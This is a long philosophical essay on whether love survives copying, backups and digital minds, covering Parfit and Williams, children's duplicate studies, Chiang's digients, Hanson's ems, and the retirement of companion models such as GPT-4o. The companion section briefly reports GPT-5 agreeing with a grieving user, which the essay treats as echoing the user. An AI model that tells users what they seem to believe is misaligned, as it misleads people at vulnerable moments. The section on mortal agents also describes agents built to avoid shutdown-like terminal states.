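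Parfit considers why the newcomer might refuse. He may believe that each person has something like a soul, which the machine can't copy, but Parfit argues that there is no such thing. He may think that Mary has died. Parfit replies that what matters in survival is that somebody's memories, intentions and character continue one's own, by whatever means, so being replaced by a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. Or the newcomer may have loved one particular body. Parfit doubts that anybody does. He follows Anthony Quinton, who said that even a man obsessed with a woman's body only wants a body of a certain kind. According to Pomona College's *Reading Williams* (1999), Williams and Quinton each thought that his own theory of personal identity best explained why people care about particular people. If none of these reasons applies, the newcomer's love has simply stopped, which Parfit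 thinks happens only with an inferior kind of love.

Nagel's community is a strong counterexample to the view that we love bodies. By the age of forty-five, Mary would have used the machine about fifteen times. If her husband of ten years loved only her body, he would have been widowed ten times without noticing. But someone who thinks that the machine kills people can say that he did fail to notice ten deaths, so Parfit's advice to the newcomer depends on his theory of survival being right.

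### Why a copy might not do

Niko Kolodny's "Love as Valuing a Relationship" argues partly against the idea that people love one another for their qualities. If Walter loves Mary because she is funny and brave, anyone as funny and brave gives him as good a reason for love, and an exact copy gives him the same reason. On that view, Mary only seemed irreplaceable because nobody could supply another. A defender could add qualities that concern the past, such as being the woman who sat up with Walter's dying father. But then the past makes Mary irreplaceable, and her humor and courage have little to do with it.

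Kolodny thinks that Walter's reason for loving Mary is their relationship. She is his wife, and a stranger with the same qualities isn't. In "Love and History", Christopher Grau also connects irreplaceability with history, building on Robert Kraut's comparison of love with names. The name "Napoleon" refers to a particular man because people's use of it traces back to him, so it wouldn't refer to an exact duplicate on another planet. Likewise, Walter's love is for the woman it traces back to. Grau also distinguishes irreplaceability from constancy. Walter might stop loving Mary one day, even though no one else could have taken her place.

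Kieran Setiya holds that it is never irrational to love someone, whatever their qualities or history, because being human is reason enough. Everybody provides the same reason, but that doesn't make people interchangeable, because a reason to love each of two people isn't a reason to accept one in place of the other. A mother has the same reason to love both her sons, but if the elder dies, the younger is no substitute. On Setiya's view, a copy of Mary would be one more person whom somebody might love.

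Copying therefore threatens love if love is for a person's qualities, but not if it is for the person as such. If love depends on shared history, whether copying threatens it depends on what counts as sharing that history. Mary's copy would remember sitting up with Walter's father, and Parfit thinks the memory is enough. Someone stricter could say that she would have to be the woman who sat up with him.

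### Two Marys and one Walter

Suppose that Mary and Walter have been married for nineteen years and have a daughter, Hannah. A machine records Mary without harming her and makes a second Mary in the next room. The first Mary drives home. She has lost very little, unless she minds that someone else now knows everything she told Walter in private. Walter and Hannah have lost nobody. The second Mary remembers marrying Walter and giving birth to Hannah, loves them both, and finds that another woman has gone home to them. Strictly speaking, she may never have had a family to lose, because she is only a few minutes old, but that would hardly comfort her. Her position is much like that of a bereaved wife and mother, except that Walter and Hannah are alive and she could phone them.

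Suppose instead that the machine destroys Mary as it records her. The second Mary drives home to her family, and Walter and Hannah notice nothing. Parfit (1987) says of a similar story that friends and relatives might never know. Whether Walter and Hannah have lost anyone depends on whether Mary survived, and theories of love can't settle that. Kolodny, Grau and Setiya can all agree that Walter loves Mary and still have to ask whether the second Mary is Mary.

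In both cases the second Mary has the same relation to the woman Walter married, and only the first Mary's fate differs. If Walter ought to love the second Mary when the first is gone, it is hard to see why he should feel nothing for her when the first is at home. Williams raised a similar difficulty for theories that base personal identity on memory and character. If being Mary meant being the only person with Mary's memories and character, somebody could turn a copy into Mary by getting rid of the other one, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that identity isn't what matters, and he accepts that if he divided into two people, the woman who loves him would love them both.

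Walter could accept that too and still go home with the first Mary. She is already living that marriage with him, and he can't carry it on as before with both Marys. The second Mary would then have a claim on his affection, but not an equal claim on his company. This seems a reasonable compromise, though she could rightly find it cold.

Parfit also describes a case between these two. A machine sends a replica of a traveller to Mars but damages the traveller's heart, so that he will die within days. The traveller talks to the replica on a screen. The replica loves the same wife, and promises to look after the children and finish the traveller's book. The traveller is a little consoled, and Parfit argues that he should be consoled much more. The replica will not remember the traveller's last few days, but people who take certain sleeping pills also forget the half hour before they fall asleep,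 and nobody thinks of that as dying. Parfit admits that his view is especially hard to believe in this case.

His view is even harder to believe from the wife's side. Afterwards she will have a husband who remembers their wedding, and that is worth a great deal. But until then she is with a frightened man, and she could hardly tell him that he had nothing to complain about because someone else would soon take his place. If they say things to each other in those days that they had never managed to say before, only she will remember them, and she will have lost the man she said them to.

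In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Mark Walker argues that moving a person's mind into a computer would preserve the type but not the token, and that one may have good reason to think uploading worthwhile anyway. This is easier to accept on behalf of the person who uploads, because her book will get written and her children will still have her advice. But if her husband loves the token, he loses something that these benefits don't replace.

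### Two couples

Suppose next that the machine copies Walter along with Mary and leaves the originals unharmed. The copies still have each other and remember the same nineteen years together. But they have lost Hannah, their house and their jobs, because those stay with the original couple. If Hannah were copied as well, the copies would still have to find somewhere to live.

The second Mary was therefore miserable in the first case because there were two wives and one husband. When the machine copies two people who love each other, their love seems to survive. On a very strict view of history, it does not, because the second couple have only just met. But they would probably still celebrate their twentieth anniversary the following year, and it is hard to see what mistake they would be making about each other.

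A mix-up would test the strict view better. Suppose the two Walters get into the wrong cars on the way out, and nobody notices. If love is for qualities, or if remembered history is enough, nobody has lost anything, but on the strict view both Marys have gone home with strangers. If the couples found out within the hour, most people would probably want to change back, though they might struggle to say why it mattered. If they found out ten years later, many would refuse. The strict view can explain the wish to change back, and either view can explain the refusal, because by then each Mary has lived for ten years with the Walter she took home.

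In the most painful case, the machine destroys Mary and makes two replicas, and nobody copies Walter. Neither replica is the original, so Walter can't choose between them by going home with the woman who never left. Both remember the marriage and want him back. Parfit says that the woman who loves him could not give two of him the undivided attention that she and Parfit now give each other. He adds that if both replicas want to elope with somebody who wants only one companion, they will have to compete.

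If Walter divides his seven evenings a week equally, each Mary gets three and a half. Each has lost half of her husband's company and has to live with knowing that he spends the other evenings with the other Mary. Walter hasn't lost a wife, but he has lost a marriage in which he never had to divide his time and attention. His obligations have also doubled. Parfit suggests that people can promise to help someone "and all of your later selves". A vow in those words would seem to bind Walter to both Marys, and nobody could keep it to both as fully as he had kept it to one.

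Here copying does damage a marriage, by making Walter's time scarce. Emil had the same trouble without any copying, when his daughter and his depressed friend needed him in the same months. Copying Walter too might solve the problem, unless both Walters preferred the same Mary.

### Blankets, goblets and a hamster

These cases rely on guesses about how people would feel if they met an exact copy of someone. Psychologists can't make such a copy, but they can persuade children that a machine copies things, as Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom did for *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008). According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the children were aged three to six and the machine was a conjurer's cabinet. An accomplice behind a screen slipped a matching object into it.

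Hood and Bloom compared children who had a toy or blanket they took to bed every night with children who just had a favourite toy. The first group were less willing to accept an identical replacement. A quarter of them refused to let the machine copy their object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back afterwards.

In another study, six-year-olds saw a metal goblet and its apparent copy. Some heard that the goblet was special because it was silver, and others because it had once belonged to the Queen. The children thought that a copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but that the Queen's goblet was worth more than any copy. This suggests that they didn't simply distrust the machine, but thought a copy lacked the value that came from the Queen having owned the original.

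Hood and Bloom conclude that young children become attached to individual things independently of any qualities they can perceive. That counts against the idea that all attachment is to qualities, at least for blankets. History seems to matter, since Lehman and colleagues found in 1995 that two-thirds of four- and five-year-olds with an attachment object said they had owned it since infancy. However, a child who refuses to put her blanket in a strange cabinet may only be afraid of not getting it back. The University of Bristol describes a girl called Laurel, who lost her toy mouse and received a copy knitted from a photograph. She was delighted but never grew as attached to it. Laurel could see that it was different, so her story shows little about exact copies.

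A blanket also has no memories, so when the machine copies one, only the child remembers their past together, whereas Mary's copy would remember her marriage as well as Walter does. A later experiment comes closer to Mary's case because it used a live hamster. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that seemed to duplicate the animal and asked what the new hamster had in common with the old one.

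According to Scientific American, most of the children thought both hamsters had physical features such as a broken tooth, but about half thought the new one would not share the old one's memories. When the experimenters introduced the first hamster as Dax, about 70 per cent doubted that its mental traits had been duplicated. Hood suspects that a name makes children see the animal as more human and more unique. In a second study, the children thought the hamster's memories were less likely to be duplicated than events captured on a camera. So they seem to have thought of a mind's memories as a special case, rather than doubting that records of the past could be copied in general.

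These doubts affect how we should interpret any preference for an original pet. A boy who believes that the copied hamster won't remember him has an ordinary reason to want the old one, since it knows him. Philosophers stipulate that the copy remembers everything, but real people might not believe it. If Walter turned the second Mary away because he thought her memories were fake, we couldn't tell from his refusal whether he loved Mary for her qualities, for their history or for herself.

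*Individualism and the Extended-Self* describes a study in which about 240 adults in the United States and India imagined a machine that could make an exact copy of a valuable object, such as a painting by a famous artist. Participants in the two countries differed in how they valued authentic objects. The preference for originals is therefore probably partly a matter of upbringing, and one can't assume that the reactions of children in Bristol are typical of love everywhere.

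### When copies grow apart

Williams hoped that copies would become easier to love as individuals when they grew apart, and Parfit agrees that a shared history would draw a lover away from the type and towards one copy. Parfit imagines fifty replicas of Greta Garbo at thirty. A man might begin by loving Garbo in general, and one or two of the replicas might love him back. After a few years with one of them, he would no longer be content with any of the others.

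But growing apart doesn't explain why Mary is irreplaceable. Suppose that one of the two Marys moves to Lisbon, becomes a sailing instructor and never speaks to Walter again. After ten years she is very different from the other Mary, but she is no harder for Walter to replace, and she may have become irreplaceable to people in Lisbon whom he has never met. Somebody could then use the machine to copy her, and the new woman would match her in every respect. If her irreplaceability depended only on her differences from other people, copying her would end it.

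If Walter has spent the ten years since Monday with the other Mary, he has nursed her through pneumonia and she has forgiven him for something stupid, so the woman in Lisbon can't take her place, even if the two are still remarkably alike. A new copy of the wife he lives with would remember the pneumonia, and Walter would face Monday's choice again. He would have reason to be kind to the new copy, and probably to love her, but he would still want his wife to come home. A copy can therefore become irreplaceable to somebody as anyone else can, by sharing a life with them.

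Copying a person mostly shows what the love for them was attached to. If a man stopped caring which Mary came home as soon as he heard there were two, he had presumably loved her qualities all along. Most people's reactions would be more mixed. A widower offered a perfect copy of his wife might accept gratefully and still mourn the woman who had died. Parfit would call his grief unjustified, but it could also mean that he had loved his wife's character, their history and the woman herself, and that the copy restored only some of these.

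Copying might also change what people love, and this seems the better reading of Williams's fear. People who grew up surrounded by Mary Smiths might learn to want a Mary Smith the way people want a good production of *Figaro*. Americans and Indians differ in their attitudes to originals, which suggests that such habits can vary. A person who had never learned to love anyone in particular would have lost something, even if no single act of copying had harmed anybody.

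When Mary Smith is copied, we can at least identify the original, because her body never left the room. Among a hundred copies of a digital mind started from one record, there might be no original. Clara can still have a friend among them. If the same copy always answers her, then after a few years it is the one she has argued with and confided in, and she could reasonably object if the designers assigned her another. Williams assumed that copies would not share their experiences, and found it far from clear what sharing them would mean. Copies of a digital mind might be able to pass their memories to one another every night. Clara would then meet a friend who remembered her whichever copy answered, but each copy would again remember a million friends and hear of twenty-seven deaths a day.

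## Digital minds with backups

Ted Chiang's science-fiction story *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about a company called Blue Gamma that raises digital creatures, or digients, to sell as pets that can learn to talk. A few days before the launch, a lion cub named Lolly rolls down a hill, hits a toy bridge and swears. She has picked up the word from a trainer, so the company's co-founder orders his staff to restore the whole group from backups made three days earlier. The digients lose the word and also their discovery that they can roll down hills. A digient named Jax had just run to tell his trainer, Ana, about the discovery, and she still remembers it.

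In Chiang's story, the digients lose three days of their lives, but nobody dies and no second Jax competes for Ana's affection, so the puzzles about Mary Smith and her copies don't arise. The story is fiction and isn't evidence about real digital minds, but it describes in unusual detail what else a mind with backups could lose.

### How long a mind could last

Backups can make a digital mind very unlikely to die. Suppose an operator keeps three records of the mind in different cities, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in a million. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, give the general rule that if each of *N* records fails with probability *μ* in a given period, all of them fail with probability *μ* to the power of *N*. They assume that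 the operator quickly replaces any record that fails.

No fixed number of records can last forever, because even a tiny risk adds up over endless time. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that a mind has some chance of lasting forever if the number of records keeps growing, even as slowly as the logarithm of time. In the example, the operator could keep three records for the first 9,000 years, four for the next 90,000, five for the next 900,000, and so on. The risk of losing every record is 0.9 per cent in the first period, 0.09 per cent in the second, and ten times smaller in each later period than in the one before. These risks add up to 1 per cent, so the mind would have about a 99 per cent chance of never dying.

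That figure depends on the failures being independent, which Sandberg and Armstrong call "in practice a very hard problem". A fire in one city would not damage the records in the others, but all three may be lost if their operator goes out of business. If such a shared cause has a 0.1 per cent chance of striking each year, the mind has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century. Its half-life, the time by which it has a 50 per cent chance of being lost, is about 693 years. Keeping ten records instead of three would hardly change either figure.

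The 0.1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and is probably too low for a company. At 5 per cent a year, the half-life would be less than 14 years.

How long two minds last together matters for love. If two partners have separate operators, each with a 0.1 per cent annual risk of closing, each partner has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. The chance that both do is about 13.5 per cent, and the chance that exactly one does is about 46 per cent. If they share an operator, the chance that both last is about 37 per cent, and neither is left to mourn the other if it closes. Some human couples hope to die at the same moment, and two digital minds could come close to arranging this by sharing an operator.

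Backups greatly reduce a digital mind's risk of death over a long life but don't remove it, so those who love such a mind can still lose it. Hägglund's argument requires only that this loss be possible, however unlikely. An annual risk of death of 0.1 per cent is roughly what people in their thirties face in rich countries, and nobody thinks such a low risk makes them hard to love.

A stored mind also needs something to run on. In Chiang's story, the virtual world where the digients live closes, and its owners move everybody to a newer one. Jax's software doesn't work there, and rewriting it costs far more than his remaining supporters can afford. Jax's owners set up a private copy of the old world, but it is almost empty, and his human friends visit less and less. Archives around the world hold millions of records of digients like him, but this doesn't help those digients, because nobody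 is willing to run and raise them.

### Losses that a backup doesn't undo

The table lists seven ways a digital mind or its friends might suffer a loss, and what a backup can do about each.

| Loss | What a backup does | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Restarts the mind from the last record | Everything, if one cause destroys all the records |
| Time since the last backup | Nothing | The mind forgets what its friends remember |
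| Estrangement | Can return both friends to a time before the quarrel | The cause of the quarrel, and good times from the same period |
| Betrayal | Can make the victim forget it | It still happened, and the betrayer may remember |
| Drift | Preserves the friend as he used to be | The earlier friend has missed the years since |
| Deletion by an owner | Helps if someone else has a record and may run it | Everything, if the owner deletes the records too |
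| Separation by long suspension | Keeps the mind unchanged | Its friends have lived through the time it missed |

The time lost since the last backup usually matters least. If the machine running a mind fails once a century and the operator backs the mind up every night, it loses about half a day each time, or five days in a thousand years. Most people forget more than five days of an ordinary month. But it would still matter which days were lost. If Clara apologised to her digital friend on Wednesday and it was then restored from Tuesday night's backup, it would still be hurt, and she would have to apologise again.

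Two of Chiang's digients, Marco and Polo, ask for this kind of forgetting. They have the same design and treat each other as brothers, but they fall out badly over whether it was fair that Marco came into existence first. When waiting doesn't help, they ask their owner, Derek, to return them both to the week before. Polo says he wants to be happy, not angry. Derek refuses, because he wants them to forgive each other.

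Marco and Polo have a reasonable case for being restored to before their fight. Both want it, and they would lose a week. But one of Blue Gamma's customers twice restores her disobedient digient from an earlier record, and each time the disobedience comes back. Marco would still be the elder, so he and Polo would probably have the same fight again. They would also still not know how to make up, whereas friends who have forgiven each other once have some reason to think they could do it again. Forgetting by agreement might do no harm if two tired friends had said something cruel that neither meant.

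A betrayal is different because the friends aren't in the same position. Suppose that Otto, the mind in the warehouse, tells a friend's secrets to her rival, then persuades the friend's operator to restore her from a backup made the day before she found out. She trusts him again, but only because she doesn't know what he did. Few people would call that a repaired friendship. If he were restored too, neither of them would remember the betrayal, but the rival would still know her secrets.

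Drift is the gradual loss of a friend who changes into someone one no longer cares for, as when a shy botanist becomes a general over eight hundred years. If he were a digital mind, his wife might still have a backup of the botanist. Running it would give her back the man she married, but to him the wedding would be recent, and he would find her eight centuries older. The general would also still exist unless she had him deleted, which he might reasonably oppose.

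Suspension stops a mind without destroying anything. Tibo, another digient, returns after his owner has suspended him for a month and insists that a trip from the month before happened yesterday. When his friends convince him that it didn't, he is sad. Ana assumes he is sorry he missed a visit to the zoo. Jax tells her, "Not because missed zoo. Sad missed month." Jax doesn't want to be suspended, and Ana says she won't do it, but she later has to, to protect him from hackers.

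Tibo felt nothing while he was suspended, so he can't have missed anyone. The harm is that his friends had a month without him and he can't catch up on it. A month is easy enough to make up for, but after fifty years a human friend might be dead, and the mind would be bereaved the moment it woke. When some owners propose suspending their digients until they can pay for the move, Derek warns that "temporary becomes indefinite becomes permanent", and Ana has never heard of anyone restarting a digient after more than six months.

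### Friends at different speeds

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson forecasts a similar world, a society of "ems", or emulated people, which are software versions of particular human brains. He tries to work out how they would live. According to its website, the book covers death, immortality, friendship and love, and being an em seems good to most ems.

According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, Hanson expects ems to fall in love, make friends and look for lasting partners much as humans do. Most of an em's companions would be slightly different copies of itself, or copies from other long-established clans that it works with in teams. He also expects ems to make "spurs", copies that exist for perhaps two subjective hours to finish a task and then end.

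In this forecast, ems could have backups and still lose part of themselves every working day. Suppose two spurs of different ems share a task and get on unusually well. When they end, nobody remembers their conversation unless someone has found a way to pass on their memories. The original ems have lost nothing they knew about. That would be harder to say if the spurs had spent two years together instead of two hours, because a friendship would have ended along with both friends. A backup made before the task would restore each em only as it was before they met.

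Hanson takes for granted in his forecast that ems have feelings. The economist Bryan Caplan complains at Econlib (2016) that the whole analysis tacitly assumes that ems are "just as human as you or me", and that an agnostic author would have given about half the book to biological humans instead of roughly 2 per cent. If ems felt nothing, they might still pair off and stay together, but this would not be love on any account that requires joy or pain at another's fortunes.

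Ems could also lose one another by thinking at different speeds. *Scott's old review of Hanson's Age of Em on social life* reproduces a joke by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a copy of Elon Musk dates a copy of Taylor Swift. The couple can consult records of how other copies of the two have got on. Then his employer moves him to a job that runs at 10,000 times human speed, while her nightclub runs at 100 times human speed and won't pay for more.

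He now lives a hundred times faster than she does. If she pauses for ten seconds before answering a question, he waits nearly 17 minutes. A backup doesn't help, because neither of them has lost anything it could restore. He could suspend himself between her sentences, but then he would miss most of what went on at work. Unless they find someone to pay for them to run at the same speed, they will drift apart, as human couples can when one of them has to move abroad.

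A human friend's eight hours of sleep would feel like about eleven months to a digital mind running at a thousand times human speed. It would have to slow down or pause to have an ordinary conversation. Most human friends would probably see that as a considerable kindness, particularly if the digital mind had other things to do.

### Friendship taken apart

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be better at friendship than humans. The paper mainly concerns whether digital minds could get much more well-being than humans from the same resources. According to some theories, certain goods make a person's life better whatever the person feels about them, and friendship is usually on the list. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship "might be boiled down to its basic constituents", such as loyalty, understanding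 of each other's personalities and interests, and a shared history. Designers could then combine these as efficiently as possible, so that digital minds might have more and deeper friendships than humans, over far longer periods.

They say much less about love, which appears once, in a list of things humans want, alongside sensory pleasure, knowledge, social connection and achievement. They think virtual reality could easily supply close equivalents of all of these, so a digital mind could have such preferences and satisfy them with few resources. They don't discuss whether love depends on loss, risk or a limited life.

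Mutual understanding is the easiest to speed up of the three parts of friendship they name. Two digital minds might let each other read their memories, and learn in an afternoon what human friends take years to find out. Much of that understanding would be worth having, though they would miss the pleasure of being told. Loyalty is harder. A designer could make a mind unable to abandon a friend, but loyalty that survived any betrayal would be as troubling as affection that survived any cruelty. A designer might do better to give the mind a strong tendency to be loyal and leave it free to act otherwise.

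A designer can't give two minds a shared history. If someone implanted in both the memory of nursing each other through a bad winter, the memory would be false, however warmly they felt about it. They would have to live through the winter together, though it could pass quickly for everyone else. At a thousand times human speed, two minds could share ten years in less than four days. So Shulman and Bostrom are right at least that digital minds could have long friendships quickly.

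Ana comes to a stricter conclusion in Chiang's story. After raising Jax for years, she thinks that if common sense takes twenty years to acquire, it takes twenty years to teach. But her reason is that digients need human company. Researchers in the story put copied digients on islands of their own and run them very fast, and at first every group forgets what it has learned and turns wild. A few groups avoid this after the researchers redesign the islands, but none makes the progress they hoped for. Humans can't speed up to keep pace with digients, but two mature digital minds that had already learned how to be friends would not have that problem.

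On either view, a record is valuable because of the time that went into it. Ana points out that anyone could copy twenty years of experience cheaply, but that each copy would still have lived those years and so would deserve some respect. A backup of Jax would preserve Ana's work as well as his memories.

Shulman and Bostrom also give a reason to doubt that digital friendships would last. A company could delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with an adult mind of the newest edition, which would earn more on the same hardware. They think economic pressure could lead to "very frequent erasure" of obsolete minds. These minds could have lived for centuries but would die young unless somebody paid to keep them. If so, the friendships would be short because the friends were replaceable workers, and backups would help little unless someone had a reason to use them.

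### Whoever keeps the records

Someone can also use a backup against the mind it is meant to protect. In Chiang's story, hackers copy a digient called Nyyti, one of Jax's classmates, switch off the safeguards that limit the copy's pain and broadcast his torture. Nyyti's owner still has the original, unharmed. The copy has everything that made Nyyti dear to his owner, but he has nobody to help him. A human mother may fear for her daughter, but she doesn't have to fear that a stranger will copy her daughter and hurt the copy.

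In a less violent proposal, a company called Binary Desire offers to pay for moving the digients to the new virtual world if it may sell copies of them as sexual partners. Its technicians would adjust what a digient enjoys and keep restoring it from earlier backups for months, until it reliably fell in love with the customer. The company promises that the digient will never suffer and that its feelings will be genuine. Ana objects that the customer would never have to accommodate the digient, and says "that's not a real relationship".

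Her objection is strong, and it doesn't depend on sex. Someone who can undo every disagreement never has to give way. The digient might love the customer sincerely even though it didn't choose him, since people don't choose whom they fall in love with either. It is fully vulnerable in the relationship and would presumably be hurt if he left. He risks much less, because he could restore it to the previous month's backup if it ever disappointed him.

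The digients disagree with Ana. Marco says that he already likes what Blue Gamma made him like, and that a change isn't wrong if the digient agrees to it beforehand. Derek eventually accepts the offer on Marco's behalf, partly to spare Ana from taking a job that would alter her brain chemistry. Ana can't believe Derek has done it. His decision about a record does the worst damage in the story to a friendship between two people, and Ana's trust can't be restored from a backup.

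Care could look quite different if the mind had some say over its backups. Derek and Ana both plan to register their digients as companies, so that the law would treat them as persons. A mind with that status could keep its own records, choose who else might hold them and refuse to be rolled back. It would then have roughly as much control over its past as a human has, and it could also ask a trusted friend to restore it after an accident.

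### Companions that people have lost

Relationships with AI companions already end in ways the table describes. The evidence is about human loss and doesn't show that any of these systems felt, or could feel, anything when people stopped talking to them.

In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an app that offers an AI companion, stopped it from engaging in erotic role-play. The companions still existed, but many users felt that theirs had become somebody else. The next month the company let longstanding users go back to the earlier version, which worked much like restoring a backup. Users of Soulmate, a smaller rival, had no such option when it closed at the end of September 2023. The closure ended every companion at once, as the shared cause of loss does in the survival arithmetic.

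OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, more gradually. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the company made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after they protested, and then announced that it would end access through its programming interface in February 2026. Under the slogan #keep4o, users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless". According to the paper's title, the newer models had not become less empathetic. If that is right, at least some users missed something other than empathy.

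For some users, the model was an individual. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user whose companion was called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." On this view, the name and the shared past weren't enough without the particular model. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, describes others who acted as if a companion could survive a change of model. They tried to move theirs to GPT-5 by writing out instructions about personality and style, and some said it had worked. One grieving user said their companions were "nothing like themselves" on the new model, and that GPT-5 had agreed they were not the same. GPT-5's agreement is poor evidence, since a model may echo what a user seems to believe.

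People disagreed because a companion of this kind has several parts. Millions of users share the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The saved conversations and instructions belong to one user's relationship with the companion. Replika's users kept their conversations and instructions but lost part of how the companion behaved. A user who moves Rui to GPT-5 keeps the conversations but changes the weights.

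In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This is a kind of backup and a more serious commitment than Soulmate's users had. But to keep talking to a retired model, a user also needs the company to run it and needs their past conversations, which the weights don't contain. The promise alone leaves that user in roughly the same position as Tibo's friends while he was suspended.

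Knowing that a companion still exists may make its absence harder to bear. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities for AI companions, reports grief that users compare to losing a human. Users who thought the change to their companion was reversible got stuck in cycles of trying to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves reported more closure. People who post in these communities are probably more attached than most users, so the study doesn't show how common these reactions are. But the findings are consistent with the experience of families of missing people, who often find it hard to mourn while there is still a chance of hearing from them. If a company keeps a retired model, users would be better off knowing whether the company intends to run it again.

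## Machines designed to be able to die

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose exposing some artificial agents to the permanent loss that software backups are meant to prevent. They think that agents that can be harmed, and even die, will have to look after themselves, and that this could lead them to look after others. The team, which includes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, has in mind jobs such as caring for old people and responding to disasters. They take their main ideas from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose work others have often used to argue that computers can't care about anything.

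### Computers that don't give a damn

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, says that Haugeland was drawing on Heidegger, for whom care is a way of being involved in a world where some things matter and others don't, more than a feeling of affection. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) explains Haugeland's point by saying that people try to get things right because they can die if they get them wrong, whereas a computer doesn't care where its next hour of electricity will come from.

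Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher in the same tradition, distinguishes reckoning from judgement. A system that reckons manipulates symbols without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. Judgement requires that commitment and a sense that something is at stake. Smith doesn't require the ability to die, so a machine that can't die might in principle be capable of judgement, though he doesn't see how current methods would produce such a machine.

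In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) treats death as essential to care. On his reading of Heidegger, people know that they will die, which makes their choices urgent, and this urgency gives rise to care. He argues that an AI model doesn't die and therefore doesn't care, and he calls the pursuit of general AI a category error that confuses calculating with caring. In one of his examples, a hospital program that has to cut costs turns away expensive patients. It can't ask whether cost was the right thing to minimise, because nothing matters to it.

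However, mortal administrators have turned away expensive patients too. Shakeri admits that people and institutions often behave this way, but says a person can at least feel that something is wrong. This difference is real, but it doesn't seem to come from mortality, since an administrator who lies awake over a refused patient is thinking about the patient, not about her own death.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that "An AI cannot die and thus cannot care." It concludes that anyone who tells a child that a chatbot cares is lying about what care is. The claim that an AI cannot die is doubtful for any mind whose records can all be lost. The claim that it cannot care uses "care" in two senses. In Heidegger's sense, a being cares if anything at all matters to it. Rousse points out that this is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their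 business as much as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its patients. If the argument works, it shows that nothing would matter to a machine that cannot die, whether chess or children, but it doesn't show that a mortal machine would care about children.

### Death as an engineering term

Christov-Moore and colleagues use Heidegger's terms to name formal properties of an agent. An agent has sensors, a policy that chooses its actions, and actuators that carry them out. "Being-in-the-world" means that these parts belong to the environment, so events there can change them. A chess program has very little of this, because losing a game can't impair its ability to read the board. "Being-towards-death" means that, unless it acts, the agent drifts towards terminal states, which no action can get it out of. A robot that did nothing would eventually reach one as its battery ran down and its joints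 seized up.

Their argument from death to care has roughly four steps:

1. An agent that drifts towards terminal states has to keep itself in working order.
2. To do this for long in an unpredictable world, it has to keep its options open.
3. Other agents can widen or narrow its options.
4. So it has reason to protect other agents' ability to act, and may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

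"Empowerment" measures an agent's options by roughly how much influence its actions have on what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A robot that can reach eight states has 3 bits. If damage to its arm leaves it only two, it has 1 bit, and in a terminal state such as death it has none. An agent that maximises empowerment over a long period will therefore try to avoid injury as well as death.

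The fourth step is the weakest, because neither of its two routes to concern for others extends to everyone who needs care. The first is that other agents are worth protecting because they are useful, which gives a robot in a nursing home little reason to help a resident who can do nothing for it. The second is that the agent has no fixed boundary between itself and the world, so it can come to include whatever it can predict and coordinate with. But most parents love their newborn babies, who are unpredictable, coordinate with nobody and narrow their parents' options for years.

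Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They propose definitions, an argument from death to care, and simulations in which an agent's sensors wear out or its memory decays. Their evidence comes from other researchers' simulations, which give agents something like hunger. They consider one by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man the most relevant to care.

### Hunger as a reward

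Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, within narrow bounds. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a reward from which an animal or a program could learn. They define drive as the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state, or set point, and reward as the reduction in drive:

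reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose a woman's set point is 37 °C and her temperature is 38.5 °C, so her drive is 1.5. If a cool bath brings her down to 37.4 °C, her drive falls to 0.4 and the reward is 1.1. The same bath would take a healthy person from 37 °C to 35.9 °C, raising her drive from 0 to 1.1, and the reward would be −1.1. Whether the bath is rewarding therefore depends on the state of the body beforehand.

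Keramati and Gutkin proved that if future rewards count for somewhat less than present ones, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set point over time. Without this discounting, a dangerous fever that ended would carry no net penalty, because the reward for recovering would cancel the punishment for falling ill.

Yoshida and Man extend the idea to two agents. One of them, the possessor, can get food. The other, the partner, can't. In some of their simulations each agent's ideal energy is 0, its drive is the square of its distance from 0, and a meal adds 0.1. The researchers can also couple the agents, by counting part of the partner's drive as the possessor's own:

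*D* = *D*(possessor) + *w* × *D*(partner)

They set the weight *w* at 0.5. Suppose the possessor's energy is −0.2 and the partner's is −0.8, so their drives are 0.04 and 0.64. The table shows what the possessor gains from each use of a single meal, ignoring the small amount of energy both agents use at every step.

| Possessor's choice | Its own drive afterwards | Partner's drive afterwards | Reward without coupling | Reward with coupling |
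|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the meal | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Pass it to the partner | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.075 |

The possessor does better to eat the meal unless it is coupled with its partner, in which case it does better to pass the meal on because the partner is much hungrier.

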